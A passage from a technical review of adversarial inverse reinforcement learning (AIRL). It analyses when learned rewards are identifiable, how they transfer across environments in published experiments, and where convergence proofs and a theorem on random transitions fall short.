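So the demonstrations determine the total reward of each finished text, up to a constant shared by all responses to the same prompt, but not how that total divides among the tokens. The learned reward therefore cannot reliably show which words made a response good. The demonstrations also do not allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, since each prompt is the root of its own tree.

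An option to stop at any point can link all the groups in the tree if stopping always leads to one shared end state, which would then be a sibling in every group. This is a strong assumption, because the reward on arriving there would have to be the same for every text, so no reward could depend on whether a text is finished. If each finished text is its own state, as in the example, the groups stay separate.

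### When the reward head sees actions

Fu and colleagues' general formula allows the reward head to depend on the action, as g(s,a). The guarantee then disappears completely. For any function h at all, the choice

g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s') + h(s)

makes the score equal log π_E. These are exactly the rewards that Cao and colleagues' theorem lists as consistent with the expert's policy. With h = 0, the reward head is log π_E itself, and the learner repeats the old policy everywhere. With h = V, it is the true reward. Both fit perfectly, as do all the rewards in between, so which one training finds depends on the starting values and the details of the optimiser.

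Restricting g to states avoids this, but the recovered reward can then be wrong if the expert's true reward depends on the action. In the original building, the expert who likes taking action 1 and doesn't care which room it is in behaves exactly like the expert who likes room 1. AIRL with a state-only reward head fits this expert perfectly, but it assigns room 1 a reward 1 higher than room 2 and wrongly predicts that the expert will switch to action 2 after the door swap.

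Including the last action in the state does not help here. In the original building, nobody ever enters room 2 by taking action 1, so the state (room 2, last action 1) is missing from the record and its reward could be anything.

Rawat and Rust consider this a serious limitation for economics, where rewards usually depend on what people do. For example, a shopper's reward for buying includes the price, which is a cost of that action. They note that state-only rewards and deterministic transitions are both rare in economic applications.

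### What a deadline adds

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, even action-dependent rewards can be recovered up to a constant in a deterministic environment. This seems to contradict the results above, but the paper's expert stops after a known number of steps T, follows a reward that does not change over time, and may behave differently as the deadline approaches.

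Over an infinite horizon, potential shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the total discounted reward, and the expert can't influence the initial state s₀. Over T steps, shaping adds γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The expert can influence the final state s_T, so shaping changes what the expert does near the end.

In a run of 100 steps, only the last choice can distinguish the three rewards given earlier for the two-room expert. No rewards follow that choice, so the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp r(s,a). The expert who likes room 1 gets the same reward for either action, so it takes action 1 with probability 0.5. The expert who likes action 1 takes it with probability 0.711, and the one who prefers room 2 but likes action 1 even more takes it with probability 0.858. At every earlier choice, all three take action 1 with probability 0.711.

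The paper's condition concerns a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. The graph is coverable if, from some starting pair, there is a number of steps, the covering time, after which the agent could be at any pair. When every pair can eventually lead to every other, a graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. For such graphs, the reward can be recovered from a long enough run exactly when the graph is aperiodic. A run of twice the covering time is long enough, and a computer can test for aperiodicity in time proportional to the number of arrows.

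When every state can lead to every other, decomposability is a stricter condition than aperiodicity. A periodic environment, like the courier's, visits its groups of states in a fixed rotation, so it cannot be decomposable. But an aperiodic environment can also fail to be decomposable. A version of the cart with finitely many positions and speeds is an example. It is aperiodic because the cart can stand still, and a single self-loop is enough for that. With a deadline, the two drivers can be told apart by their second-to-last push. The last push comes too late to affect either driver's reward. The second-to-last push can still change the final speed but not the final position, so the driver who values speed tends to accelerate and the driver who values position pushes at random.

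The paper's practical advice is to design experiments with this in mind. A neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should make sure the mouse can stay in place. This precaution may not be enough for AIRL, which fits a single policy to all time steps and so mixes the few informative choices near the deadline with the many uninformative ones before it. AIRL could use the informative choices if the policy and the shaping head h depended on the number of steps left but the reward head did not, with h set to zero after the last step.

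## Tests of whether learned rewards transfer, 2017 to 2026

The theory guarantees the right reward only at an exact equilibrium, when transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends on the state alone. A robot simulation with a finite set of demonstrations meets these conditions at best approximately, so we need experiments to find out whether AIRL's rewards are useful. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another reason to test by showing that conditions that guarantee transfer when the learner knows the expert's exact policy no longer guarantee it when the learner has only demonstrations.

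Researchers have run four kinds of test, which measure different things. The first three score behaviour by the true reward, which the learner does not see during training.

| Test | Procedure | A wrong reward that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Run the trained learner in the original environment | GAIL's flat reward |
| Retraining | Train a new learner on the learned reward in the original environment | The trivial reward, log π |
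| Transfer | Train a new learner on the learned reward in a changed environment | A reward of 5 and 0 in the two rooms, instead of 1 and 0 |
| Direct comparison | Compare the learned reward with the true one in every state | None, apart from a constant |

The third row holds for a learner with no entropy bonus, which settles in room 1 whenever room 1 has the higher reward, before and after the door swap. It gets a perfect transfer score even if the learned difference in reward between the rooms is five times too large.

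### Random problems with 16 states

Fu and colleagues made a direct comparison in only one experiment, which used decision problems with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. Every action taken in state 0 earned a reward of 1, and all other actions earned 0. With so few states, they could compute soft-optimal policies by repeated updating, without neural-network policies or trial and error.

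AIRL with a state-only reward head recovered the true reward up to a constant. With a reward head that also took the action as input, it recovered something close to the soft advantage. When new policies were trained on each reward under newly drawn transition probabilities, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the action-dependent reward led to behaviour only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

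The theorem for deterministic transitions does not cover these problems, so the theory did not guarantee that the reward head would be correct. The success is encouraging, but it was observed on some small problems and does not confirm the proof. Fu and colleagues also show the match as a coloured grid and do not report a numerical error.

### A moved wall and two disabled legs

The two larger tests in "Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2017) measure transfer. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to go left around a wall during training and right around it in the test.

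In the second, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learns to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, says that they cut the gear ratio of the disabled joints from 150 to 1, which makes them about 150 times harder to move. The intact ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

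All the methods used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Reward sees the action? | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | Yes | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | No | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | Yes | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | No | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Policy copied by GAIL, not retrained | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
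| TRPO on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the input to the reward head. The action-dependent version imitates well in the original environments, but in the transfer tests its reward leads the point mass back towards the blocked path, and the ant makes no progress. GAN-GCL's failures are weaker evidence about reward transfer because it also had trouble learning the original tasks.

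Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour under their state-only rewards as "optimal or near-optimal". That is fair for the maze, where AIRL closed 98% of the gap between the copied policy's score and the score under the true reward. For the ant, it closed only about half the gap, scoring 130.3 compared with 315.5 under the true reward, though learning a reward that gets a crippled robot moving is a real achievement.

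Several things could explain the shortfall. The demonstrations contain few states in which the ant crawls face-first, so the network has to extrapolate there. The standard reward for this robot also includes a small penalty for effort, which a state-only reward head cannot express exactly because the penalty depends on the action. It is also unclear whether the ant's environment is decomposable. A transfer score alone cannot distinguish these explanations from the optimiser failing to find good behaviour.

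### Imitation on the standard benchmarks

Fu and colleagues also ran four ordinary imitation tasks with 50 demonstrations each. They say this amounts to "testing on the training set", since nothing changes between training and test.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
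| AIRL, action-dependent | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

AIRL and GAIL score about the same on imitation, so a good imitation score is not evidence that a method has learned a reward. The version of AIRL whose reward transfers is the worse of the two versions at imitation on all four tasks. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, it scores half as much as the expert, perhaps partly because the task's standard reward also penalizes effort.

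### Later versions and rivals

Later researchers often replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less interaction with the environment because it reuses stored experience. SAC also adds its own entropy bonus.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reimplemented AIRL with SAC as a baseline for their own method, and report "tremendous tuning". The AIRL baseline reached 1% of the expert's return on the hopper, 19% on the half-cheetah and 0% on the ant and the two-legged walker, whether it had one, four or 16 demonstrations.

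These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose AIRL with SAC nearly matched the expert on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah. Zhang and colleagues updated the policy several times for each discriminator update and used a million steps of expert data, whereas Ni and colleagues used at most 16 demonstrations. Ni and colleagues also report making the baselines' "rewards/discriminators" state-only. If this applied to AIRL's whole score, with no shaping head, then copying the expert was not an equilibrium. Either way, the two papers show how much imitation scores depend on the implementation.

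Ni and colleagues' method, f-IRL, trains a soft-optimal policy on a state-only reward with no shaping head. It compares how often the policy and the expert visit each state, and raises the reward along trajectories through states the policy visits too rarely. They tested the learned reward by using it to train new policies from scratch in the original environment. These policies earned 93% of the expert's return on the hopper, 88% on the walker, 102% on the half-cheetah and 82% on the ant. An older method that fits the maximum-entropy model without AIRL's discriminator did about as well, but AIRL's reward for the half-cheetah gave −3%.

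They also repeated the disabled-ant test, where f-IRL scored 141.1 and the maximum-entropy method 145.5. Their table gives AIRL 130.3 and the true reward 315.5, the same figures as in Fu and colleagues' paper, so they appear to have copied them instead of rerunning the methods. They list −29.9 for the copied policy, which is Fu and colleagues' figure for the maze. The AIRL score was three years old and came from a different optimiser, so a lead of 11 to 15 points does not show that either method transfers better than AIRL. f-IRL, the maximum-entropy method and AIRL all scored less than half of what the true reward achieved.

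Another experiment adds the learned reward to a new task as potential-based shaping. Shaping of this kind never changes which policy is best, so the experiment can succeed even if the learned reward is wrong.

Arnob wanted a single version of AIRL that both imitates and transfers. He combined it with SAC and compared four variants. The learner's reward was either the discriminator's log-odds or the reward head alone, and the reward head saw either the state or the state and action. A learner trained on the log-odds gets two entropy bonuses, the one already in the log-odds and SAC's, which has weight α. A learner trained on the reward head alone gets only SAC's bonus, which is correct when α = 1 because the shaping term missing from the reward head does not affect the optimal policy. Arnob got the best imitation from a state-only reward head, and reports that the learned reward could retrain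 policies in the changed maze and on the disabled ant.

*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a transferable reward that depends on both state and action, a kind of reward that, in theory, AIRL cannot generally identify. The method ties its shaping term to the agent's "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. This removes the ambiguity, but it gives the true reward only if empowerment matches the expert's value function. In the two rooms it does not, because both rooms offer the same two moves and so have the same empowerment. A score that fits the expert exactly then leaves the trivial reward in the reward head, and that reward fails after the door swap. Successful transfer on a particular robot would therefore not establish that the method works in general.

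Two other methods aim at rewards that generalise. Hoshino and colleagues' OPIRL (2022) builds on AIRL and reuses old experience so that it needs less new interaction with the environment. Szot and colleagues' BC-IRL (2023) chooses the reward so that a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations, whereas maximum-entropy methods choose a reward that is high around the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues credit OPIRL with generalising to unseen environments, but in their comparison it did worse than their own best combination.

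### Five transfers with different optimisers

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test of AIRL among these studies. They used Fu and colleagues' two pairs of environments and added three more. In the new pairs, they transferred the reward from the simple maze to a more complicated one, from a third maze to that same complicated maze, and from the ant to an ant with legs twice as long.

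They varied the optimiser in both stages, using either SAC or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO that learns from fresh experience. They ran each combination five times and report the runs as learning curves.

Rewards learned with PPO and reused with SAC did well in all five transfers, close to SAC trained on the true reward. These results held for six versions of each reward saved late in training, so they did not depend on exactly when training stopped. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever optimiser reused them, even though AIRL with SAC imitated the expert well.

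The published algorithm reuses the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), instead of the reward head, but it is unclear whose policy appears in the formula for D. If it is the old learner's policy, a perfect training run would give a reward of zero everywhere, since D would be 1/2. If it is the new learner's policy, the log-odds equal the full score plus an entropy bonus. That would transfer properly, because the shaping term follows the state that the agent reaches. The good results make more sense if the formula uses the new learner's policy.

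### Does soft actor-critic spoil the reward?

Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that AIRL with SAC cannot produce a disentangled reward. They start from an expert who maximises the true reward r with no entropy bonus:

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ E[Q(s',a')].

The learner has a bonus of weight α, and its reward r' satisfies

Q'(s,a) = r'(s) + γ E[Q'(s',a') − α log π(a'|s')].

They assume that the two agree on the policy because Q' = Q − k for some function k of the state. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

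r'(s) = r(s) + γ E[k(s')] − k(s) + γα E[log π(a'|s')].

The last term depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the original environment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAC leaves the reward entangled, while PPO does not.

The extra term arises only because the learner has an entropy bonus and the expert does not. If the expert has the same bonus, as in the case Fu and colleagues treat, −α log π appears in both equations and cancels. The proof in their appendix uses the soft Bellman equation for both rewards, although Zhang and colleagues write that the theorem rests on the ordinary one.

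The two assumptions also conflict. An expert with no bonus takes only the best actions, while a soft-optimal learner gives every action some probability. Their policies can be identical only if all the actions in each state are equally good. Then log π is minus the logarithm of the number of actions. If every state has the same number of actions, the extra term is a constant and does no harm.

SAC can still distort the reward if the learner trains on the log-odds, because the surplus entropy bonus keeps the learner from quite matching the expert's occupancy. This mismatch biases the reward head. In the two-room example, starting in room 1 with α = 1, the learned reward is 1.30 higher in room 1 than in the other room, when the difference should be 1. With α = 0.2, the difference is 1.08.

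The size of this reward's error depends on the original environment, so Zhang and colleagues are right that the reward isn't perfectly disentangled. But it still favours the correct room. After the door swap, a new learner with an entropy weight of 1 would head for room 1 with probability 0.763, compared with 0.711 under the true reward. This kind of error doesn't look large enough to explain a near-total failure to transfer, although it could be worse in a complicated environment.

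A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), reports the same five transfers but attributes the results to the variance of off-policy training, in which a policy learns from experience that an older policy collected. The paper considers an update that multiplies each stored step by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. The further apart the policies are, the more this ratio varies and the noisier the updates become. The paper still says that the reward from SAC "cannot be exhaustively disentangled", but it no longer includes the entropy proof.

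The new explanation also has a gap. Standard SAC does not use these ratios, because it draws the next action afresh from the current policy, and the update in Arnob's version does not use them either. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou therefore calculate the variance for a different algorithm.

Old experience can also distort the score. As Arnob describes it, his discriminator takes the learner's steps from a store that includes earlier policies, but the formula for D contains the current policy. The learner's probabilities then no longer cancel out of the best score. Suppose the learner in the two rooms already copies the expert perfectly, but half of the stored steps come from an earlier policy that chose between the two actions by coin toss. The best scores for the two actions then differ by 1.31 in room 1 and 1.49 in room 2, instead of the correct 0.9 in both. The learner would move away from the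 expert's policy until the old steps left the store.

The experiments cannot show which of these explanations is right, because PPO and SAC differ in both the entropy bonus and the use of old experience. Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, an off-policy method with no entropy bonus, but its results varied widely between runs even on imitation. They attribute this to its deterministic policies, which explore too little. A cleaner test would train SAC on the reward head alone with α = 1, which would remove the surplus entropy while still reusing old experience. If the reward still failed to transfer, the entropy bonus would not be the cause.

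### Poker and language models

More recent work has moved to harder tasks and mostly away from transfer. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) adds three things to the action-dependent form of AIRL. The policy also learns to predict the expert's actions directly. The discriminator can also learn from the true rewards on the expert's steps, where these are available. Random noise in the learner's actions keeps the discriminator from training only on expert-like play.

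In six standard control tasks, new agents trained on Hybrid-AIRL's learned rewards did at least as well as those trained on AIRL's. The reward can be plotted for one of the simpler tasks, MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right, and the new agent never learned to rock. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured different actions in different places, and its agent reached the top.

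The main test of Hybrid-AIRL used two-player limit Texas hold'em and over a million recorded decisions by human players. Agents trained only on the learned rewards played against one trained on the game's actual payout. Margins are measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, and professionals consider 50 sizeable. AIRL's agent lost by 693, while Hybrid-AIRL's won by 96.

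This is an impressive way to train a poker player, but it provides little evidence about whether the learned reward is correct, because the true reward in poker is the payout, and the learned reward outperformed it by giving feedback after every decision. The experiment is also not a clean test of transfer. The opponents changed from people in the records to a random player in training, but Silue and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect of that change. They state that the method does not recover disentangled rewards. They also found that the amount of direct imitation that gives the best policy may not give the best reward for training a new agent.

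Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal's experiment, in which a language model trained on a discriminator's score gave better answers, has similar limits. It measures how useful the score is only on the original task. A transfer test could reuse the score under a new rule, such as a much shorter length limit. To compare the learned reward directly with a known one, researchers could write a reward, train a model on it, use that model's answers as the demonstrations, and check whether the discriminator ranks new answers to a given prompt in the same order as the written reward. The comparison would have to use whole answers, because demonstrations do not determine how the reward is divided among the tokens.

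## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

AIRL has only one equilibrium when the score is unrestricted, but alternating updates may still fail to reach it. Suppose an expert in the two rooms starts in either room with equal probability and changes rooms one step in ten, so it spends half its time in each. The learner starts as an almost perfect copy, but spends 51% of its time in room 1. Each round retrains the discriminator until it is the best classifier, then replaces the learner with the soft-optimal policy for the new score. The learner's share of time in room 1 goes from 51% to 46%, 63%, 17%, 93% and 6%, and then alternates between about 94% and 6% forever.

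Room 1 appears slightly too often in the learner's samples, so the discriminator lowers the score there. Because this expert usually stays where it is, even a slight preference for one room adds up over many steps and changes the learner's occupancy a lot. Near the equilibrium, each correction overshoots by a factor of 3.7.

Smaller steps solve the problem here. If the learner moves only a tenth of the way in log-odds to its new optimum before each retraining, the error in its occupancy shrinks by almost half each round. With very small steps and an exact discriminator, the learner follows the gradient of −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), as explained earlier. This divergence is convex in the learner's occupancy, so a learner that visits every state and has a separate probability for each action in each state cannot get stuck at any policy other than the expert's. The argument does not extend to neural networks,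 which cannot adjust each probability separately.

### Convergence proofs for related games

Researchers have proved convergence for several games like GAIL's. In each, the reward tries to make

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r)

large and the policy tries to make it small, where ψ is a penalty on the reward.

*On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) studies linear-quadratic control, the setting of Kalman's 1964 inverse problem. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) allows general transition rules and nonlinear rewards. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses two-layer networks for both the policy and the reward.

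| Setting | Main assumptions | Error after T policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic control | Exact gradients, a stable starting policy, a strongly convex penalty, restricted step sizes | Squared gradient falls like 1/T; eventually the error shrinks by a constant factor per update |
| General transition rules | Many reward updates before each policy update; an objective strongly concave in the reward's parameters | Falls like 1/√T, or 1/T for TRPO with an entropy bonus |
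| Two-layer networks | Transition rules of a linear type; very wide networks; learners that never neglect the expert's states | Falls like 1/√T, down to a floor set by the penalty's weight |

The proof of the last result requires networks whose width grows like T⁶, so halving the error takes four times as many updates and networks about 4,000 times as wide.

The policy guarantees also differ in strength. Guan and colleagues bound the average error of the individual policies, so a policy picked at random from a long run is usually good. The neural-network theorem covers only a mixture, which picks one of the T policies at random at the start and follows it from then on. A learner can meet this weaker guarantee without converging. In the flipping example, an equal mixture of the two final policies spends half its time in each room, so it earns as much as the expert under any reward that depends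 only on the room, although neither policy behaves like the expert. Such a mixture may be good enough for imitation, but AIRL takes its reward from a single discriminator, which never converges in this example.

None of the three proofs shows that the game recovers the expert's reward. Once the occupancies match, the first term of the objective is zero for every reward, so the best reward is the one that minimises the penalty ψ. In these proofs, ψ depends only on the reward's parameters, so the reward that minimises it carries no information about the expert. An exact match can be an equilibrium only if the expert happens to be optimal for that reward.

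Cai and colleagues write that their unique equilibrium recovers the globally optimal policy and reward. But their proof of uniqueness requires a penalty, and their argument that the learner copies the expert assumes there is none. With the penalty, the learner generally reaches a compromise between the expert's behaviour and the reward that the penalty favours. They also note that behaviour determines the cost only up to a positive multiple, because their expert has no entropy bonus to set the scale.

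None of the three proofs covers AIRL's discriminator either. They assume a reward that changes only when its own parameters change, whereas AIRL's learner receives f − log π, which changes with every policy update. AIRL's discriminator and policy also optimise different objectives, so training isn't a minimax problem over a single objective. The small-step argument above applies to AIRL, but only if the discriminator is exact and the probabilities can be adjusted separately.

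### The entropy bonus and C-GAIL

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models GAIL's training as a dynamical system, using differential equations for how the discriminator and the policy change. It then checks whether both stop changing at the desired state, where the learner copies the expert and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. If the equations still change either one at that state, training cannot converge to it.

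At the desired state, the discriminator stays fixed, but the policy changes if GAIL includes an entropy bonus. A constant output of 1/2 gives every action the same reward, so only the bonus can favour one policy over another, and it pulls the learner towards more random behaviour. Luo and colleagues omit the bonus for the present action from their proof, but their conclusion holds unless the expert already has the highest possible discounted entropy. Without the bonus, the policy stays fixed too.

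The proposed remedy is a controller that adds a term to each equation. The discriminator's term pulls the discriminator's output towards 1/2 with strength k, and the policy's term cancels the drift that the bonus causes at the desired state. With these terms, training provably converges from nearby starting points in a simplified one-step problem.

The proof has a sign error in a determinant, which makes its conditions stricter than necessary. With the correct sign, the desired state is stable even when k is zero, so the policy's term is enough to stabilize it. But calculating this term requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm, C-GAIL, therefore leaves it out and keeps only the discriminator's term. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee.

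With an entropy bonus, the practical version of C-GAIL can move the point where training settles further from the expert. In an earlier example, the expert picks one of two options with probability 0.711, and a GAIL learner with a bonus of weight 1 settles at 0.572. Adding C-GAIL's pull lowers the learner's probability to 0.562 for k = 1 and 0.528 for k = 10, because the pull weakens the reward while the bonus keeps its full weight.

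C-GAIL nevertheless worked well in experiments on five simulated robots. It reduced the swings in the learner's scores and, late in training, more than halved a measure of the distance between the learner's states and the expert's. These experiments built on a version of GAIL that trains its policy with TD3, which has no entropy bonus, so the gains probably come from a steadier discriminator rather than a better equilibrium.

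### Does the objection apply to AIRL?

This drift does not occur in AIRL, where the learned score exactly offsets the bonus once the learner copies the expert.

The discriminator's updates also behave better. Consider a single choice, where the expert takes action a with probability p(a) and the learner with probability π(a). Differentiating the discriminator's objective with respect to f(a) gives

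p(1 − D) − πD = π(p − exp f) / (exp f + π).

This is positive when the score f is below log p and negative when f is above it, so each small update moves f towards log p, whatever the learner is doing. The learner moves towards the soft-optimal policy for f, which approaches the expert's policy as f approaches log p. In GAIL the discriminator has no such fixed target, because its best output depends on how often the learner takes the action.

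With several states, the best score also depends on how often the learner visits each state, and the flipping example shows how badly the score and the learner can then fail to settle as each responds to changes in the other. AIRL can perform poorly even though its equilibrium is correct. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, it scored −121 on the ant task, compared with 2,087 for GAIL and 2,408 for the expert.

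Extra weight on entropy brings the drift back. Fu and colleagues report an entropy weight of 0.1 for three of their robot tasks and 1.0 for the maze, but don't make clear whether these are added to the −log π already in the reward. If they are, even the smaller weight would lower the learner's probability of action 1 in the original two-room example from 0.711 to 0.701.

### Maximum likelihood and finite data

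Maximum-likelihood methods avoid some of these difficulties by fitting the reward directly instead of through a classifier. Zeng and colleagues (2022) and Renard and colleagues (2024) studied such methods with finite-time guarantees.

The closely related min-max loss is the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can earn, minus the reward the demonstrations earn. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this loss is convex in the weights. Its minimum depends on the data, not on the current learner, whereas the best score AIRL's discriminator can reach changes with the learner. Minimizing the loss takes more computation, because each exact gradient requires the soft-optimal policy for the current reward.

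Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation when data are unlimited. With finite demonstrations, the equivalence still holds if transitions are deterministic, but random transitions add a term that reflects the chance outcomes of transitions in the demonstrations.

They also prove that if the expert's reward is in the class and transitions are deterministic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. The squared error in the reward's weights falls at the same rate, and no method can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds on the loss fell only in proportion to 1/√n.

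However, the theorem measures errors in the weights by how much they affect behaviour. Suppose an expert makes 100 choices in the two rooms, without discounting, and its reward is *a* for being in room 1 plus *b* for taking action 1, with true values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The first 99 choices depend only on *a* + *b*, and the last depends only on *b* because the expert receives no reward in the room it leads to. With 16 demonstrations, the typical error is 0.06 in *a* + *b* but 0.5 in *b*. The imitation will be very accurate for nearly the whole run, even though the data barely show whether the expert is rewarded for the room or the action. That difference determines where a new learner goes after a door swap.

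These rates hold for an exact minimum of the loss and a reward with known features. They do not apply to a neural network used as AIRL's discriminator, which is trained on a different loss and may not reach its minimum.

### Old samples and memorised demonstrations

The theory also assumes that the discriminator is trained on the true occupancies, but in practice it is trained on samples, which are very unbalanced. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can learn from 200 expert steps but may need 25 million steps by the learner. A flexible discriminator can memorise those 200 steps. It will then give low scores to other steps that the expert would have taken, and the learner will be rewarded for matching the recorded states instead of the behaviour that produced them. To limit this, Kostrikov and colleagues penalise steep gradients in the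 discriminator.

Even an accurate discriminator can produce a reward that is difficult to reuse. Late in training, the learner no longer makes beginners' mistakes, so the discriminator can stop penalising them. A new learner trained from scratch on that reward will then make those mistakes. Fu and colleagues therefore also train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

Old samples also distort AIRL's score, as the previous section showed. The error is small if the policy has barely changed over 20 rounds, but it can be much larger with a store that keeps experience from the whole of training. Reweighting the old samples to match the current policy would correct this in principle, but the weights are hard to estimate and could make the updates noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues use such a store with GAIL-style discriminators and leave the weights out. They report that training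 still works well, using about a tenth as much interaction with the environment on average. This is good evidence that imitation works without the weights, but not that a reward learned this way would be accurate.

### Episodes that end early

The convention of giving zero reward after an episode ends can encourage a learner to prolong or shorten the episode, depending on the form of the learned reward.

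GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it favours long episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert walks from A to B and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. Moves from A to B make up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so the best classifier outputs 1/2 for them, which gives a reward of 0.693. It outputs 2/3 for the move to the goal, a reward of 1.099, and 0 for the move back, a reward of 0. (The paper prints base-10 logarithms, which does not affect the comparison.) With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour, so the learner has no incentive to drop the detour.

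AIRL's log-odds can be positive or negative, but early in training they tend to favour short episodes. Against the best discriminator, the learner's average reward is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), which is negative until the learner matches the expert. The coin-tosser in the original two rooms earns about −0.18 per step, or −1.8 over an endless run. It would do better if it could end the run and receive zero, so a learner may find out how to end episodes early before it learns to imitate the expert.

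The problem remains after training, because AIRL recovers a reward only up to a constant. In the original two rooms, the true rewards are 1 and 0, but −0.241 and −1.241 are an equally valid solution for the reward head. Suppose someone adds a door to the street, and leaving through it ends the run with no further reward or bonus.

| Rewards in rooms 1 and 2 | Best total from staying in room 1, without an entropy bonus | Chance per step that a soft-optimal learner leaves |
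|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 10 | About 1 in 250,000 |
| −0.241 and −1.241 | −2.41 | About 1 in 10 |

Without an entropy bonus, a learner with the first reward stays forever, and one with the second leaves at once. The two rewards differ only by a constant, which would not change behaviour if it also applied to every step after the run ended. In this example, every step in the street would need a reward of −1.241, forever, to restore the original behaviour.

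Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state that repeats forever and let the discriminator learn its reward. In their tests with a robot arm, GAIL's positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations when the end state had a fixed reward of zero, while their method learned quickly.

Learning this reward helps AIRL only if the demonstrations include the relevant choices. When the expert could have left through the door but rarely did, its behaviour shows how much it prefers the rooms to the street. If someone adds the door after training, the demonstrations don't include that choice, and the user has to set the reward for leaving.

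## What goes wrong when the environment is random

The guarantee that AIRL recovers a state-only reward assumes deterministic transitions, and it can fail in two ways when transitions are random. First, the expert's behaviour may no longer determine the reward, so no method could recover the reward from that behaviour alone. Second, even if the behaviour does determine the reward, AIRL's two-part score may be unable to match the expert's choice probabilities, so training ends with the wrong reward and the wrong policy.

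### Equal averages are not equal values

Theorem 5.1 in Fu and colleagues' paper applies to every transition rule, including random ones. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is decomposable, meaning that chains of states connect all the states, with each consecutive pair in a chain sharing a one-step predecessor. According to the theorem, any state-only reward with the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward can then differ from it only by a constant, so it must be disentangled.

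The proof starts correctly. Take two state-only rewards, r and r', with the same soft-optimal policy, and write Δ(s) for V'(s) − V(s), the difference between their soft values. Under either reward, log π(a|s) equals the reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Subtracting one version of this identity from the other gives

r'(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) Δ(s') for every action a.

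The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of Δ at the next state must be the same whichever action the expert takes. Fu and colleagues conclude that Δ must be the same at every state the expert could reach next. This follows if transitions are deterministic, because each action leads to only one state and the expected value is just Δ at that state. But when transitions are random, different values of Δ can have the same average, so equal expected values don't imply that Δ is the same at every possible next state.

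The theorem is false for random transitions, as a small change to the two rooms shows. Suppose both actions now put the expert in room 1 half the time and in room 2 half the time. The environment is decomposable, since either room can lead to both. But the expert's choice has no effect on where it goes, so if its reward depends only on the room, it picks each action with probability 0.5. Rewards of 1 and 0 for rooms 1 and 2 fit this behaviour, and so do 0 and 1, or 100 and −100. If each action is then made to lead reliably to its own room, an expert with rewards of 1 and 0 chooses room 1 with probability 0.711, while an expert with rewards of 0 and 1 chooses it with probability 0.289.

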